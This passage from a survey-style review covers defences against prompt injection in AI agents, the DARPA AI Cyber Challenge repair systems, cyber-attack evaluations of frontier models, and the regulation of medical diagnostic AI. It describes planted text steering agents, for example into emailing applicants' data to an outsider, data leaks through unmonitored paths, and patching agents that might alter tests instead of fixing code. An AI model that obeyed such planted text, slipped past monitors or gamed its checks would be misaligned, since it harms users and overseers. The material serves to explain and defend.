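| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's words before it writes the reply | Influence the search, but not the wording of the reply |

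Map-reduce works well for sorting documents. An assistant looking for this month's invoices can send each file to a separate model that answers only whether the file is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is wrongly labeled an invoice, which its sender could also have achieved by writing a fake one. The design does not suit jobs that need one model to compare several documents in detail.

Context minimisation addresses a case that the other designs mostly don't, where the user is the attacker or has pasted in text from a malicious website. For example, a customer might try to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. To guard against this, the chatbot turns the customer's question into a database search, deletes the question, and writes its reply from the search results alone. Context minimisation is the only design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply to their two medical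 chatbots, one that explains medication leaflets and one that helps with diagnosis.

CapLite closes a gap in the plan-then-execute design by requiring the details of an action to match the user's request exactly. This is safer than trusting an extracted address, but it would interfere with Bob's request because the user left the address in the notes. Designers can reduce the damage from planted text by asking users for more information, but users must then do some of the work they wanted the assistant to do.

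### A boundary around every effect

McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, argues for building this kind of control into the programming language. He uses "effect" to mean anything a system does in the world, such as sending a message or changing a database. Every system has a limit on the effects it can produce and a limit on the effects its rules cover, and different people usually set these limits. If a company checks an agent's outgoing email for private data but not its web browsing, the agent can leak the data by putting it in a web address it visits. Adding a check on browsing closes that path but leaves open any others that nobody has thought of.

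His remedy is a language in which programs can only compute and request effects. A single boundary receives every request, checks whether the program has the required permission, and performs the effect or refuses it. Since programs have no other way to act, the rules cover everything the system can do.

McCann bases the argument on Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as never breaking a company's rules. A request for an effect, by contrast, is a short piece of structured data that software can easily check. This is a good reason to check requests instead of predicting what a program will do, but it does not show that the check has to be part of the language. McCann acknowledges that an operating system can also confine a program so that every request passes through one point, though he counts it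 as an advantage of his approach that the computing part cannot express an effect at all.

He also calculates that if a monitor covers 99% of the ways a system can act, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 actions will escape it (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). This assumes the actions are random and independent. The figure may be too high for accidents, because ordinary work may never use the uncovered path, and too low for attacks, because an attacker who finds that path will use it every time.

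A more serious limit is that checking every effect does not guarantee that the user wanted those effects. When the notification agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, the email passed through CaMeL's interpreter like any other action. McCann proves that two fully controlled components remain fully controlled when combined, while Peters-Gill and colleagues show that two protected agents may not remain protected. These results are compatible because McCann's concerns whether a check takes place and the other concerns whether an outsider can change the plan. To stop that email, the boundary would have needed to track where the instruction came from and apply a policy about it.

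McCann accepts that his boundary will enforce a bad policy as strictly as a good one and does not cover what a model tells people. He also says that most existing agent software would need rebuilding, the same obstacle that kept object capabilities from wide use.

McCann did not study usability, and admits that the approach may slow early development and take longer to learn. His measurements show only that the checks are fast. In 50 runs on his own system, a controlled operation took 0.23 milliseconds and an uncontrolled one 0.24. These timings do not measure unfinished tasks and requests for approval, which the tests of CaMeL suggest are the larger problem. McCann works for Mashin, the company that publishes the proofs, and an outside trial with ordinary developers would be better evidence than more theorems.

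### Early products

In May 2026, Microsoft released a related design, FIDES, as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports from the public. The framework labels each report as untrusted and the project's private files as private. If text in a report leads the agent to open a private file, everything the agent does afterwards counts as private, and the framework blocks the agent from posting a public comment. By default, FIDES also hides untrusted text from the main model and sends it to a quarantined one.

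Such labels can also prevent leaks when nobody is attacking. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him confidential sales figures, and Marco has asked about them. Only Alex and Priya may read her message, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. A reply based on both messages may go only to people allowed to read both. Only Alex is, so the agent cannot send the reply to Marco without approval.

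The same rule can block harmless replies. Once the agent has read both messages, its answer to Marco carries the restriction even if the answer contains nothing from Priya's message. Microsoft acknowledges that its labels can be too strict in this way. If a developer forgets to label a tool, however, FIDES treats it as trusted and public, which can make the controls too lax. McCann expects this kind of gap when developers add controls to existing software, but the release also shows that they can add useful controls without rebuilding everything.

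Microsoft has also worked with GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to add experimental support to GitHub's Copilot command-line assistant. Users must turn it on, and it does not yet cover every tool. The GitHub server behind it can label material from private projects as trusted. This is convenient but imprecise, because a colleague may have pasted in outside text.

Google's Chrome browser adopts less of CaMeL's design. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the model that plans the agent's actions still reads untrusted web pages. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, receives the user's goal and a description of each proposed action, but not the pages, and can veto the action. Other controls limit which websites the agent may use. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) describes the same critic in Chrome's automatic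 browsing for businesses. Neither source reports how often attacks succeed.

Google built both the planner and the critic with its Gemini models, so they may share blind spots. However, text on a web page cannot reach the critic directly. Unlike CaMeL's interpreter, the critic has to judge whether an action fits the user's goal. In Bob's case, it could detect that the agent was trying to email a document, but without the notes it might be unable to tell whether the address was his. Chrome is designed to ask the user before it sends a message or makes a purchase, and the user would then have to check the address.

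## The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge: open systems that find and repair software flaws

CaMeL's interpreter is ordinary software, as are the operating system and hospital database it might run beside. An attacker who finds a flaw in any of them may get around the policies CaMeL enforces. Much of this software includes open-source code that small teams or volunteers maintain. From 2023 to August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) to test whether AI systems could find and repair software flaws without human help.

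Seven of 42 teams reached the final. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstructed the competition from the teams' code, the competition database and discussions with organisers and finalists. They include members of the winning team, two other finalists and the company that organised the competition, so they had unusual access but also a stake in how the competition is seen.

### Flaws planted in real programs

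The organisers planted 63 flaws in 24 open-source projects, such as Wireshark, which inspects network traffic. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on past ones, because a language model's training data might have included the repair of a real historical flaw. The systems had to search a whole program in 16 of the 48 scored tasks and examine a recent change in the other 32, as a maintainer does when someone contributes code. Some tasks contained no planted flaw and tested only whether the systems could discover unknown ones.

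| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof: an input that makes the program crash or misbehave | 1 to 2 |
| Patch: a change to the code that repairs the flaw | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on whether another tool's warning is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle: a link between findings about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

The points roughly reflected how much of a developer's time each submission saved or wasted. The organisers tested patches against the proofs from all the teams, and reviewers later judged the patches by hand. A last-minute submission earned half as many points as an immediate one.

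Wrong submissions also reduced a team's score for the task, by 6% if half were wrong and by 13% if 60% were. These figures match a penalty equal to the fourth power of the error rate (0.5⁴ and 0.6⁴), so a team that was wrong one time in ten would have lost only about 0.01%. Software maintainers may be less tolerant of wrong reports. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *OSS-CRS* that the project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports after unconfirmed AI-written ones overwhelmed its reviewers.

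In the final, the systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The rules required finalists to publish their systems as open source.

### Inside the winning system

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the challenge with a system called Atlantis. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system starts a separate manager program for each task. The manager prepares the software for testing, divides the task's budget among specialised modules and collects their results. Each task also has its own machines, so a failure in one task should not stop the others.

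The main conventional tool is a fuzzer, which runs a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. For programs in C, Atlantis runs three fuzzers side by side and passes useful inputs between them, because each works best on different programs. Fuzzers are fast, but random changes rarely produce something like a valid spreadsheet with particular contents. Atlantis also has a tool that calculates which input would make the program follow a chosen path. According to Chin and colleagues, this tool contributed only 1.7% of the system's results.

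Language models can often work out the required format by reading the code. In Atlantis, they write short programs that generate many test inputs, which the fuzzers then vary. Other model-based modules look for risky operations and trace how an input could reach them. Human expertise improved these modules. In a test on 11 kinds of Java flaw, Claude 4 succeeded in 36 of 110 attempts with an early version of the team's notes on such flaws, and in 95 with the final version.

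The manager reruns every proof in a copy of the organisers' environment. When the task concerns a recent change, it also runs the proof on the old version, which should not crash. It then compares the sequence of function calls that led to each crash, to avoid duplicate repairs of the same flaw.

Next, several patching agents with different designs work on each proven flaw. Team Atlanta built most of them and adapted others from open-source coding assistants. The team compares this approach to N-version programming, but the agents do not vote. One good patch is enough, provided the system can recognise it. Atlantis rebuilds the program with the patch and reruns the proof to check that the crash no longer occurs. It also rejects patches that alter the test program instead of the software. The agents' instructions include these rules, but a central module repeats the checks in case an agent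 does not follow its instructions.

A patch can pass such checks and still be wrong, for example by deleting the feature that crashed. Zhang and colleagues tested two patching agents on the planted flaws and had experts review the patches that passed every automatic check. The experts rejected 20 of 53 from the coding assistant Claude Code and 26 of 57 from a simple agent that Team Atlanta had used. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced wrong colours along edges. In a program that displays medical scans, wrong colours could do more harm than a crash.

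Full systems did better, partly because some tested each patch against several proofs or ran a fuzzer on the repaired program. Still, about 16% of the patches Atlantis submitted were wrong. Its checks work like the click in Simon's safe but are less reliable, so someone who understands the program still has to read each patch.

### What the finalists found and repaired

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), taking 45 minutes per patch on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The 68% is a share of all the planted flaws, although DARPA describes it as a share of the flaws found. The systems repaired 80% of the flaws they found. Early news reports gave lower percentages because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws.

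The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and patched 11 of them. All 11 were in Java programs, CyberScoop reported, and none of the six in C programs was patched. DARPA had found similar success rates in the two languages for planted flaws, so planted flaws in C may be easier to repair than real ones, though six is a small sample. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, of which 12 had been patched.

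DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is the cost of one successful submission of any kind, so finding, repairing and reporting a single flaw could count as three successes. The teams spent $359,000 in the final, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team repaired. This figure is higher mainly because several teams often worked on the same flaw. A maintainer running one finished system would therefore probably pay more than $152 per repair but less than $8,300. Neither figure includes the two years of development.

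Atlantis won with 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences between teams to reliability. One Wireshark task needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably caused the systems from Trail of Bits and third-placed Theori to stop scoring soon afterwards. The last-placed team, Lacrosse, lost its whole system when the machine that assigned the work ran out of memory. Atlantis failed on every task from one Java project while its status signals continued as usual.

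To see how hard the flaws were, Zhang and colleagues also ran simpler tools under ideal conditions. An ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63, and the two patching agents, given a proof of each flaw, correctly repaired 31 and 33. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that applied these techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Language models still helped. Six of the seven finalists each found 7 to 16 flaws that the fuzzer had missed, many of which were in recent code changes or required inputs in complicated formats.

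### From published code to usable tools

Four teams published their systems on the day DARPA announced the results, and the other three did so later. More than six months afterwards, Chin and colleagues found all seven "largely unusable outside their original teams". The systems relied on cloud services that the organisers had since shut down, and Atlantis needed more than 20 rented machines. That verdict is somewhat harsh, because three teams had also released versions that run on a single machine. But no system had interfaces for combining one team's fuzzer with another's patching agent.

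Chin and colleagues, who are mostly from Georgia Tech and include members of Team Atlanta, built a common framework called OSS-CRS. Each system runs in its own container, an isolated compartment with fixed limits on processors, memory and spending on language models. The systems exchange test inputs, proofs, patches and reports of suspected bugs through a shared folder rather than by messaging each other, and each uses what it can. A patching agent can repair a flaw that another team's fuzzer found. If one system crashes, the others continue with the files it has shared.

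Three of Atlantis's bug-finding modules each took between one and just over four working days to adapt. Chin and colleagues then ran Atlantis on eight open-source projects, using a single machine for up to a day and at most $50 of language-model use per project. They found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious, at a language-model cost of no more than $40 per bug. They reviewed every patch themselves before sending it. When they wrote their paper, maintainers had fixed three bugs and confirmed another, but had not yet responded to the other six reports. Finding the bugs had taken only days, so maintainers' time was already more of a constraint than bug-finding.

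The experiment shows that a published system can be made usable on ordinary hardware. Chin and colleagues had adapted only one finalist's system, and had not yet measured whether combining several teams' systems finds more flaws.

The published systems also depended mostly on closed models. About 94% of the finalists' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and only one team used an open model that it had trained further. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had donated credit for their models, as ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* mentions, so teams had little reason to accept the cost and uncertainty of training open ones. A hospital that installs such a system to check its private software may therefore have to send the code to one of these companies. OSS-CRS makes switching models easier because it routes all model requests through one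 gateway and lets the user choose another model in a settings file.

### General models that attack simulated networks

By 2026, a general model could carry out some long cyber tasks with much less specialised machinery. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and, by AISI's estimate, would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes Anthropic's model, announced in April 2026, as a step up over earlier ones. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the model was the first to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In a later AISI test, a newer version of Mythos succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's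 GPT-5.5 in three.

If every step were equally hard and independent, three successes in ten attempts would imply about 96.3% reliability per step, and six in ten about 98.4%. A small improvement at each step can therefore double the success rate of a long attack, though ten attempts give only a rough measurement. The simulation is easier to attack than a well-defended network because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

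These results are not directly comparable with the AIxCC scores, because an attacker needs only one working route through a network, while a maintainer needs a correct repair that breaks nothing else. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to make repair systems simpler. They would still combine the models with conventional tools, because models produce false information and their results vary between runs. When a fuzzer crashes a program, the crash is evidence of a flaw that does not depend on a model's output.

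Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to start an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes the initiative, Project Glasswing, as a security-testing alliance with other companies, including rival AI labs. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI limits the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, to selected users.

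### The case for open defensive tools

A company that limits its model to selected users is unlikely to include a volunteer who maintains a small software library, even though thousands of hospitals and businesses may depend on that library. Restricted programmes can include the maintainers of important projects, but someone must first identify those projects. With a published system and open weights, the volunteer can check the code on her own machine without showing it to anyone else, and no company can withdraw the model halfway through the work. The same reasoning underlies d/acc, which favours defences that do not depend on a central authority.

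Shared blind spots can help defenders, even though they make two models bad at checking each other's work. Attackers who use the same tool as a maintainer will tend to find the same flaws, so a maintainer who runs it first and repairs what it finds leaves attackers less to exploit. This advantage shrinks if attackers have a better model, run the tool many more times, or search programs that nobody maintains.

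The parts of a repair system also differ in how much they help attackers. A module that searches for flaws helps both attackers and defenders, whereas one that writes and tests patches mainly helps people who can change the program. Developers could publish the repair modules freely and be more careful with the search modules, though AIxCC required teams to publish both. Published patches also carry some risk, because they show attackers where to look in copies that users have not yet updated.

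### The case for restricted access

Restricting access to a model gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers can use an equally capable one. The developer of a closed model can also watch for misuse, ban users and improve the safeguards, none of which it can do reliably once the weights are public.

The time defenders gain depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months for the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On the 32-step network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it.

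The range fits V4-Pro less well. On the simulated network, it did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not among the best even then, so its lag there was more than seven months. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few such simulations. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the results may slightly understate their abilities.

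All the closed models in these comparisons came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps AISI has measured. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would match it between August and November 2026. But AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

Four to seven months is a short time to repair software. Security researchers commonly give maintainers 90 days before publishing the details of a flaw. If a maintainer uses all 90, users have between one and four months left to install the repair before an equally capable open model appears. A cloud company can do this easily, but a hospital that updates some equipment once a year cannot. This assumes that someone finds the flaw on the first day of the four to seven months. Restricted access therefore helps most when the first users can repair widely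 used software and have enough staff to review the patches.

Sceptics cited by Epoch AI point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe. This is some evidence that the danger of a general release was exaggerated. It is weaker evidence for releasing such a model's weights, because OpenAI kept control of GPT-5.5 and could still act against users who misused it.

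Open models also cost less to run. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated an average cost of $12.50 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4-Pro at advertised prices. For the same money, either a maintainer or an attacker could search about 45 times as much code with V4-Pro. The attacker can use a finding at once, while the maintainer still has to review a patch and persuade users to install it. Cheaper models therefore help defenders more than attackers only if review and installation also become faster.

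## Medical AI: a diagnostic panel and the rules for bounded devices

Confirming a suspicion usually takes longer and costs more in medicine than in software. Doctors may wait days for a result, and the test may cost thousands of dollars or hurt the patient. A diagnostic system therefore has to choose tests well and interpret the results. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a Microsoft system that does both. A single language model plays a panel of five doctors.

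### Five roles for one model

| Role | Job |
|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Ranks the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding |
| Dr. Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests that best distinguish between those diagnoses |
| Dr. Challenger | Looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could refute it |
| Dr. Stewardship | Suggests cheaper tests that give the same information and vetoes expensive ones that reveal little |
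| Dr. Checklist | Checks that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent |

After a structured debate, the panel asks the patient questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. In one case, a 63-year-old woman had swelling and became breathless on exertion. After asking 15 questions in three rounds, the panel most suspected IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, followed by Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder of certain white blood cells, and lymphoma. Dr. Challenger noted that bone damage would point to Erdheim-Chester disease, but that a blood test for IgG4 was quicker and cheaper. The result was normal, so Erdheim-Chester disease became the leading suspicion, and the panel ordered a biopsy, X-rays of the legs and a genetic test.

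The panel can also work under a cost limit. A separate model call estimates the price of each proposed test and tracks total spending, and the panel can cancel tests after seeing the estimates.

Even without a limit, the panel often saves money by asking questions before ordering tests. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel, also running on o3, asked about hand sanitiser first, confirmed the answer with a blood test and got the diagnosis right for $795.

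### Turning published cases into encounters

Nori and colleagues tested the system on 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. Each article presents the full case at once, so the researchers gave the case file to a "gatekeeper", another language model. The panel or physician starts with only two or three sentences about the patient. The gatekeeper reveals a finding only in answer to a specific question or test order, and refuses vague requests.

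People often ask for tests that the published article does not mention. At first the gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, but this hinted that the test was irrelevant to the diagnosis, so the researchers had it invent results consistent with the rest of the case. A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

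The invented results may still make the cases too easy. For the 63-year-old woman, the gatekeeper generated the IgG4, biopsy and leg X-ray results. The panel had specified in advance which cells in the biopsy would prove Erdheim-Chester disease, and the gatekeeper, which had access to the true diagnosis, reported those cells. A real biopsy can miss the diseased tissue or give an unclear answer. The physicians used the same gatekeeper, so this affects the absolute scores more than the comparison with physicians.

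Another model, also o3, graded the final diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a score of four or five counted as correct. A diagnosis that scores four may lack a detail but would lead to much the same treatment. The researchers set the price of each visit at $300 and took test prices from the 2023 price list of a large US health system.

### Accuracy and cost

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
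|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel, no cost limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Panel, with a cost limit | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |

The 21 physicians were generalists from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. They could not use search engines, language models or other online sources, because the published answers are online. In their normal work they could look things up, ask colleagues and refer the patient to a specialist. The best of them scored 41%, which mostly shows that generalists working alone from memory struggle with cases chosen for their difficulty.

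The physicians also saw only the 56 newest cases, while the AI figures in the table cover all 304. On those 56, the panel was right 83.9% of the time. When it made one request at a time, as the physicians did, it spent $3,991 per case, about a third more than they did. The panel's accuracy advantage therefore holds under these rules, but whether it saves money depends on the version.

Comparing the panel with o3 alone is a better test of the value of dividing the work. Without a cost limit, the panel's 3.3-point gain in accuracy was not statistically significant, but the panel cost 40% less. Across models from several companies, the panel raised accuracy by 11 points on average, with larger gains for weaker models. This suggests that strong models already do much of the same work without assigned roles. Models newer than o3 may gain even less accuracy from a panel.

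The savings may not come from the roles either. One of the five roles is to save money, whereas the instructions for o3 alone included gathering enough information to reach a diagnosis but did not mention cost. A fairer comparison would add the same advice on saving money to the single model's instructions.

The panel's five members differ only in role, so their opinions are not independent, and Dr. Challenger has the same gaps in medical knowledge as Dr. Hypothesis. Playing the critic can still help the model detect evidence it would otherwise miss. Combining several panels removes some random errors, which may explain the rise to 85.5%, but it cannot fill gaps in the model's knowledge.

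Using o3 as the grader raises a similar concern, since it might mark its own mistakes as correct. Physicians checked 112 of its grades and disagreed with only five, four of which they thought were too strict, which is reassuring for these cases.

None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the study could not measure false alarms, which matter more in an ordinary clinic. Suppose five in every 1,000 patients with a certain complaint have a rare disease. If the panel detects four of the five but also wrongly flags 5% of the other patients, about 50 people would face unnecessary tests for every four correctly identified. *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, October 2026) reported that the study had passed peer review, but the results still came from simulations.

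### From simulated patients to real ones

In Google's AMIE, one agent chats with the patient while a second takes more time to check the case against medical guidelines. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* describes a comparison of AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 cases, with actors playing the patients by text chat. At the first visit, reviewers rated AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% of cases and the physicians' plans in 72%. The same article covers MIRA, a German system that uses 11 tools inside a sealed, simulated hospital record system. On 311 cases based on real emergency patients, MIRA reached the right diagnosis 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for four experienced specialists.

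Researchers in Boston tested an OpenAI model on the records of real emergency patients, which are harder to read than prepared cases. They gave it the records as they stood at three points between arrival and admission. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) reports that the model diagnosed the patients better than two experienced physicians who had the same information. However, the model worked only from text, and the patients had already received their treatment, so its answers could not affect their care.

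In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE took histories by text chat from real patients with urgent complaints at a university primary care clinic and presented possible diagnoses to them. Its lists of diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to the physicians', although it had no access to the patients' records. The study examined safety, feasibility and whether people accepted the system, and it calls for larger comparative trials.

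*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports on a trial that measured patient outcomes at 16 clinics in Kenya. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to use electronic records with or without help from a language model. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the group with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without it (2.0%).

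After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore found no clear benefit. It also found no sign of harm, and the investigators concluded that any benefit is probably modest.

Accuracy on written cases can improve far more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The two trials differ in almost every respect, but the room for improvement in each helps explain the gap. The students faced hard cases, whereas about 98% of the Kenyan patients avoided treatment failure without AI.

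Detecting a reduction in rare failures also requires very large trials. A trial would need about 11,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5%. That is more than twice as many as in Kenya, and allowing for similarities among patients of the same clinician would raise the number further. None of these studies compared a panel with a single model in patient care, so the benefit of dividing a diagnosis among roles remains untested there.

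### Intended use as a boundary

Medical-device law divides AI in another way, by limiting each product to a stated purpose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this purpose the intended use, which covers what the product does, which patients it is for and who uses it. A company has to show that its product is safe and effective for that use, not for everything the software might be able to do.

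According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices. Most reached the market through the 510(k) pathway for moderate-risk products. A company using this pathway must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market in intended use, technology and tested performance.

A device's intended use resembles a module's interface, but software does not always enforce it. Innolitics' *Delivery Date AI* lists the FDA's conditions for a program that analyses images to predict when a pregnant woman will give birth. The label must describe the intended patients, users and setting, and explain how the prediction relates to the due dates that doctors already calculate. The program must also display important limitations on screen. Doctors can learn the limits of the evidence from this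 information, but they can still use the program on someone outside the tested population.

### An X-ray program and its update

A fixed product is easy to evaluate but slow to improve. Since 2020, the FDA has let some companies include in their application a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes for the agency to approve in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan contain a description of the changes, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their effects.

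Consider an invented program that flags possible collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays so that radiologists can read those images first. The company has tested it on images from fixed X-ray machines and wants to add portable ones, which staff use at the bedside. The plan might contain the following:

- Change: retrain the model with images from portable machines, keeping the same task and the same patients.
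- Method: test the new version on unfamiliar images from both kinds of machine. It must flag at least 90% of collapsed lungs on each, with false alarms on no more than 5% of other images.
- Effects: bedside patients may get help sooner, but retraining could make the program worse on images from fixed machines.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the original product. A year later, the company retrains the model, and the new version finds 93% of collapsed lungs on portable machines but only 88% on fixed ones. It fails the test and the company cannot release it. After further training, the model finds 92% and 91%, with few enough false alarms to pass. The company releases this version and updates the label without submitting a new application.

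If the company then wants to flag pneumonia or examine children, it has to go back to the FDA, because the plan covers neither. The agency's guidance explains which changes still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

The plan's reliability depends on the quality of its tests. If the company used 200 images of collapsed lungs from each kind of machine, a score of 92% would be compatible with a true rate from about 87% to 95%, so the program might fall short of 90%. A plan that compared each version only with the one before could also let quality slip, because five updates that each lose two percentage points would together lose ten. The fixed minimum of 90% prevents this.

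Approving the tests in advance lets the company confirm that one change works without re-evaluating the whole product, much as a click in Simon's safe confirms that one dial is set correctly. The company must know what it plans to change and when the change happens.

### A general model inside the product

Generative AI, which produces new text or images, makes both conditions harder to meet. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two products, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, that draft findings for a radiologist to review. Both received the FDA's breakthrough designation in 2026, which speeds up development and review but does not authorise sale. The invented program can be wrong in two ways, by missing a collapsed lung or by flagging a healthy one. A drafted report can also name the wrong side of the body, refer to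 an earlier scan that never happened or omit a tumour nobody asked about, so its maker cannot list every error to test for.

In August 2026, the FDA set out its latest thinking in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper does not change the rules, so the 2025 guidance on change control plans still applies. By November, it had drawn more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

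The FDA's discussion paper proposes rating risk by how independently a product acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports some of its examples, in which advice to use a mild cream for poison ivy carries little risk but advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care carries a lot, even though both are only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make a firm recommendation less directive. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA does not say how much evidence each risk level would require.

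Under this approach, the manufacturer has to evaluate the finished product as people will use it, not just the general model inside. The same model can behave differently with different instructions or tools. The FDA also suggests testing whether a product stays within its intended use under prompt injection, and whether an agent stops for human approval before an irreversible action.

Graders, including language models, should be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. Microsoft's study of its diagnostic panel would not meet that standard, because o3 graded a panel that ran on o3.

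One way to simplify the evidence is to keep the general model out of the decision. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes UpDoc, a product the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a conversational interface around a fixed medical protocol. As in CaMeL, ordinary software limits what the language model can do. However, the Congressional Research Service wrote in 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. The two accounts may differ over what counts as a generative AI device. The FDA's definition, as quoted in National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), requires generative AI to be integral to the product's output or function.

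Model changes are harder to manage when the X-ray company rents its model from an AI developer, because the developer can update the model even if the company hasn't asked for a change. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and handle such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. A contract could keep one version available for a fixed period, but when the developer eventually retires that version, the manufacturer has to test a replacement on the developer's schedule.

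Innolitics has suggested rerunning a performance test every night. This would catch changes that affect many cases much better than changes that affect few. If an update makes the answer wrong in one case in 100, a test of 200 randomly chosen cases has an 87% chance of including at least one of those cases. If the update affects one case in 1,000, the chance is 18%, and repeating the same 200 cases every night does not raise it. The manufacturer would need new cases, which take experts' time to grade.

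Model developers could also voluntarily give the FDA a "master file" of confidential information about their models, including a promise to announce updates. Manufacturers could then refer to the file in their applications. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and manufacturers would still have to prove that their products were safe and effective. The FDA recognises that developers have little incentive to disclose much.

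These rules also weaken an advantage that Nori and colleagues claim for their panel. They say that because the panel works with many models, hospitals could adopt it without depending on any single one. Replacing a model is technically easy, but under the FDA's approach each replacement creates a different finished product, and its maker must show that it still works. A change control plan might cover replacements that pass a predefined test, but the more the models differ, the more that test has to check.

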